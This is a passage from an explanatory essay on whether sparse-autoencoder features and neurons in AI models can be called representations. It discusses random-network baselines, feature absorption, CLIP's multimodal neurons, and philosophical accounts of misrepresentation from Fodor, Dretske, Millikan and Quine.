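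They took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model label each one from example passages. They then gave the language model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The score was again ρ, the area under the curve. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest model.

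The features from random networks show how this can happen. One was active on the word "trainers", another on "papers", and another on "Fest" in the names of festivals. A random network scrambles its input consistently, so each word still produces a recognisable pattern of activations. Because any given word is rare, a sparse dictionary will often include a feature for it. The label "papers" then correctly describes the text that activates the feature, but it would be a reification error to conclude that the network had learned the concept of papers, because a random network has learned nothing.

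Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features that were active on many different tokens still fitted their labels well. The features with good labels in random models were mostly tied to one or a few tokens. The bridge feature responds to several languages and to photographs, so it's unlikely to be an artefact of this kind. The researchers claim only that a high average label score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something in a trained model, not that they find nothing there.

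Interventions also need a baseline before they can settle whether a label names a part of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed all the feature directions at random and trained only the rest. In a milder version, they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

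One test was an editing task in which, for example, some of the features for "Paris" are replaced with those for "Tokyo". The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Autoencoders with the milder restriction scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Their labels fitted nearly as well, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90.

The milder restriction still leaves room for learning. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.6 is far above chance. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions helps, but a score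 near 0.6 is possible without it.

The editing task also involves a search. The researchers trained a filter to choose which of more than 70,000 features to transfer, and with that many available, it can often find a combination that works. The bridge experiment is less open to this objection because Templeton and colleagues amplified a single feature that they had already labelled. A useful comparison would be to push the model equally hard along random directions. If those pushes never produced talk of bridges, the effect would be specific to that feature's direction and not the result of any large disturbance.

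### Whether there is one right dictionary

Some hopes for interpretability rest on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network represents corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that each direction stands for one thing a person can name. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, and a safety team could search it for dangerous entries. Good experimental evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions. But a system can have a tendency that none of its parts represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that habitually brings its queen out early although nothing in the program states that aim, so a catalogue of the program's parts would not include this tendency.

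If the strong hypothesis were right, larger dictionaries should converge on the correct list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its members cannot be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of the small language model GPT-2.

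A test for completeness inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

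To test whether features can be broken down, they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions. A feature for Albert Einstein was roughly a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A feature for rugby included a direction for Ireland and one for words beginning with R.

Larger dictionaries contain such compounds because training penalises active features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. With six entries, one for each colour and shape, an autoencoder needs two active features to describe a blue square. With nine entries, one for each combination, it needs only one. If the dictionary is large enough, training therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

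The Einstein feature can still be useful, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. But the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries because researchers chose that number before training the dictionary. Concluding that the model has 34 million concepts would be a reification error.

Even where a correct list exists, an autoencoder may miss it. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up directions from a set of 3,200 they had chosen in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions. The fourth type recovered 43 per cent. Having so many directions in so few dimensions makes this a hard case, and real models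 have far more dimensions. The experiment still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while finding mostly the wrong units.

Nobody has the correct list of features for a real model, so researchers check whether runs with different random seeds agree. A common method, described in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), is to pair off the features from two runs and count a pair as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeds 0.7. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that about 70 per cent of features differed between runs on the same model and data.

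The most important features could be the least reliable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 did not reappear in other runs. Across five models, two runs shared only 5 to 11 per cent of their top 50 features, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of the whole dictionary. The cause was a leading component, the same kind of object that Gould wrote about. A few enormous activations stretched the data along one direction, and each run covered that direction with a different set of features. Removing the component before training and adding it back afterwards raised agreement on the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 per cent.

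This repair supports the view that many features are more than accidents of training. So does *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a large study of different models, layers and types of autoencoder. The features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. Even these fell within the same small regions of activation space, though each run divided the regions differently. This suggests that the regions exist independently of any particular run, while the way they are divided into features depends on the run.

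### A feature that misses what its label covers

Agreement between runs cannot expose an error that the method makes every time, so researchers also need to compare its results with those of a different method. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, compared autoencoder features with linear probes at identifying the first letter of a word, a task with known answers.

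In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, one feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on a measure that reaches 1 only if a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. But the feature was inactive on the word "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe could detect the initial S from the same activation.

Another feature, which responded to forms of "short", carried the first-letter information instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching this feature off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other. After the researchers removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, switching off the rest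 had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the penalty on active features. Since "short" always begins with S, the straightforward way to represent it uses two features, one for the word and one for its first letter. The autoencoder can reconstruct the word just as accurately with one feature by including the first-letter information in the "short" feature and keeping the "starts with S" feature inactive. The researchers reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered them all perfectly, but when one appeared only alongside another, absorption occurred. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They also found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones.

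The gap is in the dictionary rather than the network. Anyone who mistook the feature for the network's own concept would conclude that the network makes an exception for "short", which the probe and the model's spelling contradict. A label score based on examples where the feature is active can miss such a gap, as with the bridge feature. This could matter for safety, because a feature labelled "deception" might stay inactive in a case of deception that a narrower feature, such as one for forged invoices, has absorbed.

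### A network that draws animals

A feature can also have a clear label and a strong effect on the output even if the network doesn't use it as a unit. Critics of sparse autoencoders have illustrated this with an imaginary network that draws whatever animal a user asks for. The first thirty layers turn the request into about fifty numbers for furriness, size, tail length and so on. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers alone and contain nothing specific to giraffes, because a giraffe is only one setting of the numbers.

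Suppose a researcher trains an autoencoder on the later layers while users request thousands of different animals. The autoencoder could describe each drawing with up to fifty active features or with a single feature for the animal. Using a single feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so she finds one for "giraffe" and one for "elephant". With a larger dictionary, she may also find one for "fat giraffe".

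The giraffe feature would pass many of the usual tests. It is active when someone asks for a giraffe and inactive otherwise. It would probably appear in other runs too, since requests for giraffes all produce similar activations. It also passes an intervention test, because pushing the activation along the giraffe direction moves all fifty numbers towards their giraffe settings, and the network draws a giraffe. The researcher has found a cause of giraffe drawings, but she would be wrong to think that the later layers use a concept of giraffe.

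Other measurements would reveal the mistake. She could count the independent directions in which the activations vary, and would find about fifty, even if the dictionary lists thousands of animals. She could change only the neck length and see whether the drawing changes smoothly, without a jump where it stops being a giraffe. She could also choose settings that match no animal in the data, such as a unicorn's. The network would draw a good unicorn, which she would not expect if it had only a list of familiar animals.

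Another test would be to remove the giraffe direction and then ask the network to draw a different animal. Two of the fifty numbers are neck length and leg length, measured relative to the average animal. If a giraffe is at (4, 3) and an alpaca, with a longish neck and average legs, is at (2.5, 0), the subtraction used earlier for the dog direction takes away 0.4 × (4, 3) and leaves the alpaca at (0.9, −1.2). The network then draws the alpaca with a much shorter neck and stunted legs. If the later layers had a separate unit for giraffes, alpacas should come out almost unchanged. Switching off the autoencoder's giraffe feature would not reveal the effect on alpacas, because the feature is already inactive on them.

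Autoencoders suit language models better than they suit this network, because a language model does a vast number of unrelated jobs, but only a few at a time, and doesn't have enough dimensions to give every job its own set of numbers. Much of the sparsity that an autoencoder finds may therefore be a property of the model. A dictionary that also has to cover Latin grammar and computer code has less room for a separate entry for every animal, so learning the fifty shared numbers may work better.

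Mistaking a label for a part of the model becomes more likely as dictionaries grow, because a larger dictionary has room for a separate feature for every combination of things the model represents. A researcher could check for this one subject at a time, such as by collecting activations only from descriptions of animals and training increasingly large dictionaries on them. If the number of animal features keeps growing while the activations still vary in the same few dozen directions, the new features are names for combinations of what the model already represents.

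## Describing a unit by appearance, by kind or by the thing it stands for

A researcher with good evidence that a unit is part of the network, and not a by-product of her method, still has to decide how to describe it. Suppose a unit in a vision model is active on every photograph she tries of the Golden Gate Bridge. She could report that it responds to red towers with cables, to suspension bridges, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, since the photographs fit all three descriptions.

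A perceptual description, such as "red towers with cables", describes a unit by how the inputs that activate it look, sound or are worded. A referential description names the thing in the world that the unit supposedly stands for. That can be an individual, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", or a kind of thing, such as "suspension bridges".

Each label leads to different predictions about inputs she has not tried. If the unit responds to red towers with cables, a red crane might activate it and the printed words "Golden Gate Bridge" would not. If it responds to suspension bridges, the Brooklyn Bridge should activate it as strongly as the Golden Gate Bridge does. If it stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, the printed name should activate it and the Brooklyn Bridge should not.

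### The wording in published work

Curve detectors are probably the best-documented units with a perceptual label. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, at one orientation. The researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to increase a neuron's activity, and curves appeared. The photographs that activated the neuron most had curves at the expected angle, and drawings of such curves activated it too. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron's activity gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

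The researchers had three more arguments based on the network's weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. First, they could read a procedure for finding curves from the incoming weights. Second, the later neurons that used the output were for things like circles and spirals. Third, when they set all the weights by hand to follow the procedure, the replacement neurons behaved much like the originals.

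This evidence strongly supports the label, partly because the network receives the curves in an image directly. One of these neurons responded strongly to plain drawn arcs, and many of the photographs that most activated it show clocks. A researcher who looked only at those photographs might have called it a clock detector, but that label would not explain its response to the arcs.

Even the label "curve" doesn't settle what a unit represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", discusses similar cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture.

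In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues also found a "pose-invariant dog head detector". A feature visualisation and the photographs that activated the neuron most show that it responds to dog heads from various angles, so no single outline explains its response. This evidence doesn't establish whether the neuron responds to dogs as a kind or to the muzzles, ears and fur that most photographed dogs share. Testing that would require images of wolves, plush toys and breeds that look very unusual. The researchers suggest using a 3D model to generate dog heads from different angles. But a rendered head only looks like a dog, so a strong response to it would fit the description by appearance at least as well as the description by kind.

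Olah and colleagues acknowledge that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Selectivity measures don't settle which description fits a unit either. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several of these measures on a large set of units in AlexNet, an older image classifier, and found that they gave divergent estimates of the units' selectivity.

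A perceptual label is much harder to defend for some neurons in OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider". These inputs don't look alike. The researchers compare this neuron with one that neuroscientists reported in the human brain in 2005. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, the human neuron responded to pictures of the actor Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors.

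The evidence rules out describing the Spider-Man neuron by appearance, but it doesn't establish that the neuron stands for one character. Ordinary spiders activate it, and so do other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. Goh and colleagues go too far when they write that it "knows his secret identity, Peter Parker", because a neuron would respond to that name in the same way if the network had learned only that the name and the costume tend to appear together.

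"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports a closer study of a Donald Trump neuron. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. More than 90 per cent of the images that pushed its activity over 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. They also searched for photographs of eleven people, including Trump, each giving a speech at a microphone. Because the scene stayed roughly constant while the person changed, these photographs test the label much better than a gallery of the strongest images does. The neuron's response roughly followed how closely people associate each person with Trump. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly than Trump did.

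The description "related to Trump" covers hats with his slogan as well as his face. Goh and colleagues therefore think of these neurons as something like topic detectors, and warn that calling them "concept neurons" could lead people to overinterpret them. This seems right, because the neuron responds to Trump's name, portrait, colleagues and campaign hats, as a neuron for a topic should.

The lack of a neuron for a particular person or place also doesn't show that the network can't recognise it. Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and the network represents them with combinations of neurons. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, although the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron.

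Templeton and colleagues label one feature "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge", and Anthropic's summary calls it "sensitive to mentions of" the bridge. Both descriptions are more precise than "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", because a mention of the bridge is a piece of text, not the bridge itself. They are also well supported by tests in other languages. The researchers first deleted any English in brackets, so the feature could not simply have been responding to the English name, and its average activity on every passage was higher than that of any other feature.

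The same model has features for kinds of things. One responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Another responds to transport infrastructure such as trains, tunnels and bridges, and even to wormholes. Several features can be active on the same mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, so a good label has to cover what its feature responds to and the others don't.

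### What appearance means for a text-only model

In a model that receives only text, the closest equivalent of an input's appearance is its spelling, wording, word order and style, so a perceptual description of a unit refers to these. For example, a unit that is active on the letters "Golden Gate" wherever they occur, including in the name of a school or a bank, can be described perceptually. The description "responds to red towers with cables" would mislead a reader unless it meant passages that mention red towers and cables.

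*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activity on it. This would show whether the feature fails to activate on its most obvious inputs, but not that it stands for the bridge, since a unit that only recognised the spelling would also activate on every instance of the phrase.

Computer code offers a cleaner test, because the text can contain both a name and the thing it stands for. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on the function name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when it defined "bar" as multiplying them. The spelling is the same, so it can't explain the difference. The feature was also active when "bar" called another function that did the adding, and inactive when that function multiplied. When they forced the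 feature to five times its maximum on a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model's output was 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

A good label for this feature is therefore "functions that add", which describes it by kind. The evidence is unusually strong because the researchers could keep the name and change what it stood for.

They can't do that with the bridge, because the bridge itself is never in the text. Passages about it also share many words, such as "fog", "tolls", "cables" and "San Francisco", and a paraphrase tends to keep many of them. A feature that responds to paraphrases might therefore represent the bridge or a group of words that often occur together. Williams and colleagues ask more generally whether language models represent real-world entities or only the syntax and distribution of words.

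One could make progress by changing what a passage is about while keeping most of its vocabulary. Take a page on fog, tolls and red cables that ends by revealing that it describes a film set in Vancouver. A unit that tracks the subject should become less active after the last sentence, whereas a unit that tracks the vocabulary should hardly change. (A model's words might also refer to the bridge because the people who wrote its training text were referring to it, which no such test would detect.)

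### Three comparisons on one unit

Three comparisons largely separate the descriptions. They test the unit on the same thing with different looks or names, on different things with the same look, and on mentions of the thing when it is absent. The table applies them to one unit in a model that accepts both text and images. The activation values are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last three columns show whether each label predicts a strong response.

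| Input | Activation (invented) | Red towers with cables | Suspension bridges | The Golden Gate Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the bridge in sunshine | 9.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of it in fog, with only the roadway and some cables visible | 7.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its name in English | 9.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its name in Japanese | 8.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The crossing from San Francisco to Marin County" | 8.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
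| Photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which is also red | 5.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photograph of the Brooklyn Bridge | 2.1 | No | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a perfect replica, without a caption | 9.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same photograph, captioned "a model built for a theme park" | 6.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "We never got to see the Golden Gate Bridge" | 9.1 | No | Yes, as a topic | Yes, as a topic |
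| Photograph of a desert with the bridge's name on a card | 8.8 | No | Yes, as a topic | Yes, as a topic |

The first five rows are all about the same bridge, but its appearance and name vary. The unit is strongly active on all five, including three without a picture, which rules out "red towers with cables" as a description of the unit.

The next four rows show other bridges. The weak response to the Brooklyn Bridge counts against the label "suspension bridges", but the 5.5 for the bridge in Lisbon is harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why a feature may be weakly active on related things. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the thing is present, or the feature might respond weakly to anything related to its main subject. The dictionary might also separate features imperfectly, other features might interfere, or the label might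 be slightly wrong. Adding the caption "Lisbon" would help distinguish the first two explanations. The activation should fall close to zero if it reflects uncertainty about which bridge is shown, but stay much the same if it reflects a resemblance between the two bridges.

The choice of comparison also affects the same unit's ρ, the score for telling two classes apart. Against photographs and sentences with no bridges in them, which would all score near zero, the first five inputs give ρ = 1. The four inputs that show other bridges are a harder comparison. The Golden Gate input scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so ρ is 0.85.

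Neuroscientists have the same choice when they describe neurons that respond to faces. Cao (2025) contrasts neurons whose activity varies with facial features, such as shape and skin tone, with neurons that respond selectively to many different images of one person. One could tell them apart by gradually blending that person's face into another's. The activity of a neuron that tracks features should change steadily, while the activity of a neuron that tracks the person should change most at the point where observers stop recognising her.

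In the last two rows of the table, the bridge is the topic but isn't in view. A unit that meant "the bridge is in view" should be inactive on both, but this one is strongly active, so a better label is "the Golden Gate Bridge as a topic". The distinction has practical consequences. Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5 per cent confidence, leaving 0.2 per cent for meerkat. OpenAI also describes a finance neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers could get the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by putting dollar signs on the picture.

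A network could still distinguish a thing from its name by combining units. Goh and colleagues found other neurons in CLIP that respond to the look of written letters. A later layer could combine one of those with the finance neuron to detect when money appears only as a written word, without changing how the finance neuron responds.

The unit's response to the replica without a caption is weaker evidence against the individual label than it seems. A tourist who mistook the replica for the real bridge would be thinking of the Golden Gate Bridge, and would be wrong. The unit may likewise stand for the Golden Gate Bridge and respond to the replica in error. The drop to 6.6 when a caption identifies it as a replica fits this explanation, provided that an equally long caption on a photograph of the real bridge causes no such drop. But if a researcher can call every awkward result an error, no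 result can refute her label, so she needs a standard for deciding which responses are errors.

### A horse unit and a cow at night

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a well-known version of this problem. Suppose a unit is active on horses and also on cows seen at night. It could be a horse unit that sometimes makes mistakes, or a horse-or-cow-at-night unit that has never made one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second label. In an example from neuroscience, Baker and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces.

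Some philosophers hold that representing something requires being able to misrepresent it. Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts these conditions for neural networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the last one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. In a footnote, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a test that a theory of content should pass, not as something that determines content. Whichever view is right, anyone who calls the unit "horse" has to explain what makes its response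 to a cow a mistake.

Fred Dretske tried in 1981 to explain content in terms of information. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that something is F only if

$$P(\text{it is } F \mid r, k) = 1$$

where k is what the receiver already knows. Suppose the unit is strongly active 100 times, 90 times on horses and 10 times on cows at night. The probability of a horse given the signal is 0.9, so the signal doesn't carry the information that there is a horse. The probability of a horse or a cow at night is 1, so it does carry that information. On this definition, no signal can carry false information, and the unit gets the label on which it never errs.

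Dretske's remedy was to say that a learning period fixes the state's content. If only horses activated the state while the animal was learning, the state means "horse", and a cow that activates it later is a mistake. Fodor replied that there is no sharp boundary between learning and later use. He also pointed out that a cow at night would have activated the state during the learning period if one had come along, so the state was never specific to horses. The first objection is weaker for neural networks, because engineers usually know when training stopped, but the second still applies fully.

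The weaker, statistical notion of information behind most probes has the same trouble. Baker and colleagues compare a person with normal vision to one who has just put on glasses that flip the image and who reaches to the left for things on the right. The second person clearly makes errors, but both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about where things are. In symbols, if g relabels the states of R one-to-one,

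$$I(g(R); X) = I(R; X)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much a state reveals about the world X. In the same way, a unit that goes silent exactly when a horse appears carries as much information about horses as one that becomes active.

Information also doesn't single out one cause in a chain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that light reflected from a dog and the image on the retina both lie between the dog and the neural activity, and it is unclear why any one of the three should be the content rather than the others. The perceptual description is correct if the content is the pattern of light, and the referential one is correct if the content is the dog.

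A researcher taking this approach would measure how probable each candidate label is given the unit's activity, on inputs that include cows at night. Probes serve this purpose, and Barez and colleagues list them among the most widely used tools in the field. These measurements are necessary under any theory, but they can't show which responses are errors.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer was that errors depend on correct responses, but not the reverse. Cows at night activate the horse unit only because horses do. If horses stopped activating it, cows at night would stop too, but if cows at night stopped, horses would still activate it. Because of this one-way dependence, the unit's content is "horse" and its response to a cow is a mistake.

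For an animal, this claim is about hypothetical situations that nobody can create. But a researcher can test it in a network by copying the model, changing the weights so that cows at night no longer activate the unit, and checking whether horses still do. She can then do the reverse on another copy.

The difficulty is that there are many ways to stop horses from activating a unit, and they give different answers. Take an invented unit that computes

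$$r = \text{outline} - \text{patches}$$

where "outline" is 1 if the picture shows a large four-legged shape, and "patches" is 1 if it shows a black-and-white coat. A horse gives r = 1. A cow in daylight gives 1 − 1 = 0. At night the patches are invisible, so a cow gives 1.

A researcher can easily stop the unit from responding to cows without affecting its response to horses. If the unit also adds 1 when it detects a mane and subtracts 1 from every total, a horse still gives 1 and a cow at night gives 0. Stopping the response to horses gives an ambiguous result, because the effect on cows depends on the method. Setting the outline's weight to zero stops both responses, which is what Fodor's theory requires for the content "horse". But if the researcher leaves that weight alone and subtracts 1 whenever there is a mane, horses give 0 and cows at night still give 1, so by that test the response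 to cows doesn't depend on the response to horses.

Fodor could say that only the smallest change matters, but in this example each of the two changes moves one weight by 1, so their size doesn't decide between them. The result also raises a doubt about the label. The unit responds to horses and to cows at night because it responds to an outline without patches, so the theory might give its content as "horse-shaped outline", which is a perceptual description.

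The measurement is still worth making. If nearly every small change that stops the unit's response to horses also stops its response to cows at night, and many small changes stop only the response to cows, the two responses probably share a mechanism that works mainly for horses. If each response can disappear without the other, the unit more likely has two separate functions.

### The frog and the pellet

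Another approach, teleosemantics, starts with biological function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, even if a particular heart fails to, because pumping blood is why hearts persisted through evolution. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each argue that a mental state's content depends on a function of this kind, so misrepresentation is a malfunction or failure.

The standard example comes from Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, who in 1959 described cells in the frog's visual system that respond to small, dark, moving objects. In a pond, these are mostly flies, and the frog snaps at them. It also snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it.

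Millikan works out what the signal means from the systems that use it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it brought in food, so the signal means "food here", and the frog makes a mistake about the pellet. Neander instead considers the function of the detector itself, which is to respond to small, dark, moving things. Evolution kept it because such things were usually nutritious. On this view, the frog correctly detects a small, dark, moving thing that happens to be inedible. The frog would be wrong if the cells became active when no such thing was in front of it, perhaps because of an injury.

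Millikan describes the frog's signal referentially and Neander describes it perceptually, although they agree about the frog's anatomy and history. Fodor argued that this history can't settle such a disagreement, because nearly every small dark moving thing where the frog evolved was food, so a frog that caught small dark moving things also caught food. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes the same general worry, that behaviour and evolutionary history may leave a representation's content indeterminate.

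Training could play the part of evolution for a network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes it as a form of artificial selection, and argues that language models can meet this condition on representation. A researcher even has an advantage over a biologist, because she may be able to inspect the training data. Suppose the horse unit belongs to an image classifier. If its training set included cows at night with the label "cow", she can check whether training acted against the unit's response to them. She calculates how the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces, changes with the unit's activity r:

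$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} > 0$$

If this holds for cows at night, less activity would have lowered the loss, so the response is an error by the standard of training. She would need to calculate this on copies of the network saved during training, because the same calculation on the finished network would tell her only what further training would do.

If the training set contained no cows at night, training could not have distinguished a horse unit from a horse-or-cow-at-night unit, and the researcher faces the same problem Fodor raised about the frog. She could train another copy of the network with such cows included, but the unit in that copy would have a different history.

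Even with complete records, training scores the output of the whole network, not of each unit. A network could recognise horses perfectly using units that each respond to a mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, as long as later layers combine them well. The derivative for the cow could then be zero because another unit corrects the output, so by this standard the unit's response to the cow is not an error.

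In a language model, the loss measures how well the network predicts the next token. A unit's function might therefore be to track text in which words about horses are likely to follow, which would lower the loss as much on a story about a unicorn as on a veterinary manual. To claim that the unit's function concerns horses, a researcher has to show that tracking horses explains the improvement in predictions better than tracking the surrounding words does.

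Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises another problem. Swampman is a physical duplicate of a person that forms by chance. It has no history of selection, so on the classic version of the view its states have no content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* considers this objection especially relevant to artificial systems. If someone set a network's weights at random and they happened to match those of a trained model, the two networks would behave identically, but on this view only the trained one would represent horses. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory relies much less on evolution, which makes it easier to apply to machines.

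*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests a standard for misrepresentation that doesn't depend on a history. It considers a network that nearly follows an algorithm for checking whether two shapes are the same. If the network departs from the algorithm on one pair of different shapes and outputs the wrong label, it is natural to say that part of the network misrepresents them as the same. But another algorithm, with this pair as a built-in exception, describes the network perfectly. One can prefer the simpler algorithm, but then whether that part misrepresents the shapes depends partly on how much the person describing the network values simplicity.

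### What the system predicts next

A more practical answer is to look at what the state leads the system to predict. Suppose a video-prediction model's horse unit is active on a dark shape in a field, and in the next frame someone shines a torch on the shape. If the model predicts a plain brown coat with a probability of 0.95 and the torch reveals black-and-white patches, the model was wrong about something it can check. If it had given each coat a probability of 0.5, "horse or cow" would fairly describe what the unit meant.

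The usual measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. The confident model gave the patches a probability of 0.05, so its surprise is 3.0. The undecided model gave them 0.5, so its surprise is 0.69. To attribute the mistake to the unit, a researcher would reduce the unit's activity on the dark scene and see whether the prediction of a brown coat weakens. This test doesn't require training records or a decision about which hypothetical change to the weights is the smallest.

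One objection is that predictions need content too. If "the next frame will show a brown coat" gets its meaning from further predictions, the explanation never ends. For a network that outputs frames or tokens, one can answer that the explanation ends with those outputs, because a researcher can compare each one directly with the next input. But then a prediction counts as wrong only if it doesn't match the input. A mechanical horse that looked and moved exactly like a real one would produce no extra errors, so the test can't show that the unit stands for horses rather than for anything that looks like a horse from every side.

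Language models raise a different difficulty. In an essay by someone who believes the Earth is flat, the most likely next word often continues a false statement about the Earth. A unit that helps predict that word works well by the standard of prediction, even if its label is "the Earth is flat". The test therefore works better for what a passage says than for whether it is true.

The training standard and the prediction standard can also give different results for the same activation. If no cow at night appeared in training, the training history doesn't show whether the response is a mistake. By the prediction standard it is a mistake, because the model confidently predicts a brown coat and torchlight shows that the prediction is wrong. A researcher can report the facts without choosing between the standards, with a label such as "active on horses and on cows in the dark, after which the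 model predicts a horse". This label is longer than "horse", but it gives both the inputs that activate the unit and what the model does next.

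## Quine's argument that recognising is not yet referring to objects

Even a well-chosen label can suggest too much about a unit. People use the noun "horse" to count horses and to identify one as the same horse they saw yesterday. A unit may be active on every horse, and the model may go on to predict a horse, without anything in the network corresponding to this counting and re-identifying. W. V. Quine raised the equivalent question about children. A child learns early to respond correctly to balls, dogs and her mother, but what more must she learn before she treats the world as containing objects? Quine called that step reification.

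Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, gives a compact version of his argument, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A child can learn to respond correctly to rain, red, her mother or a ball just by learning which stimulations are alike.
2. Nothing she has learned in this way settles whether the ball she sees now is the one she saw before or another like it.
3. Anyone who treats the world as containing objects must be able to make sense of that question.
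4. So responding correctly to balls is not yet referring to balls.

Adults do refer to balls, so Quine also has to explain how they come to do so. The rest of his account describes what a speaker adds to recognition, from putting two features in the same place to using pronouns.

### Learning what resembles what

Quine starts with the sensory receptors, because people get all their information about the world through them. Receptors hardly ever fire in the same pattern twice, so a child who learns to say "ball" has to group many different patterns together. Physical likeness alone doesn't explain how she groups them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* gives the example of two moments at the wheel of a car that differ only in whether the traffic light is red or green. Nearly all the driver's receptors fire in the same way both times, yet she brakes at the red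 light and drives on at the green.

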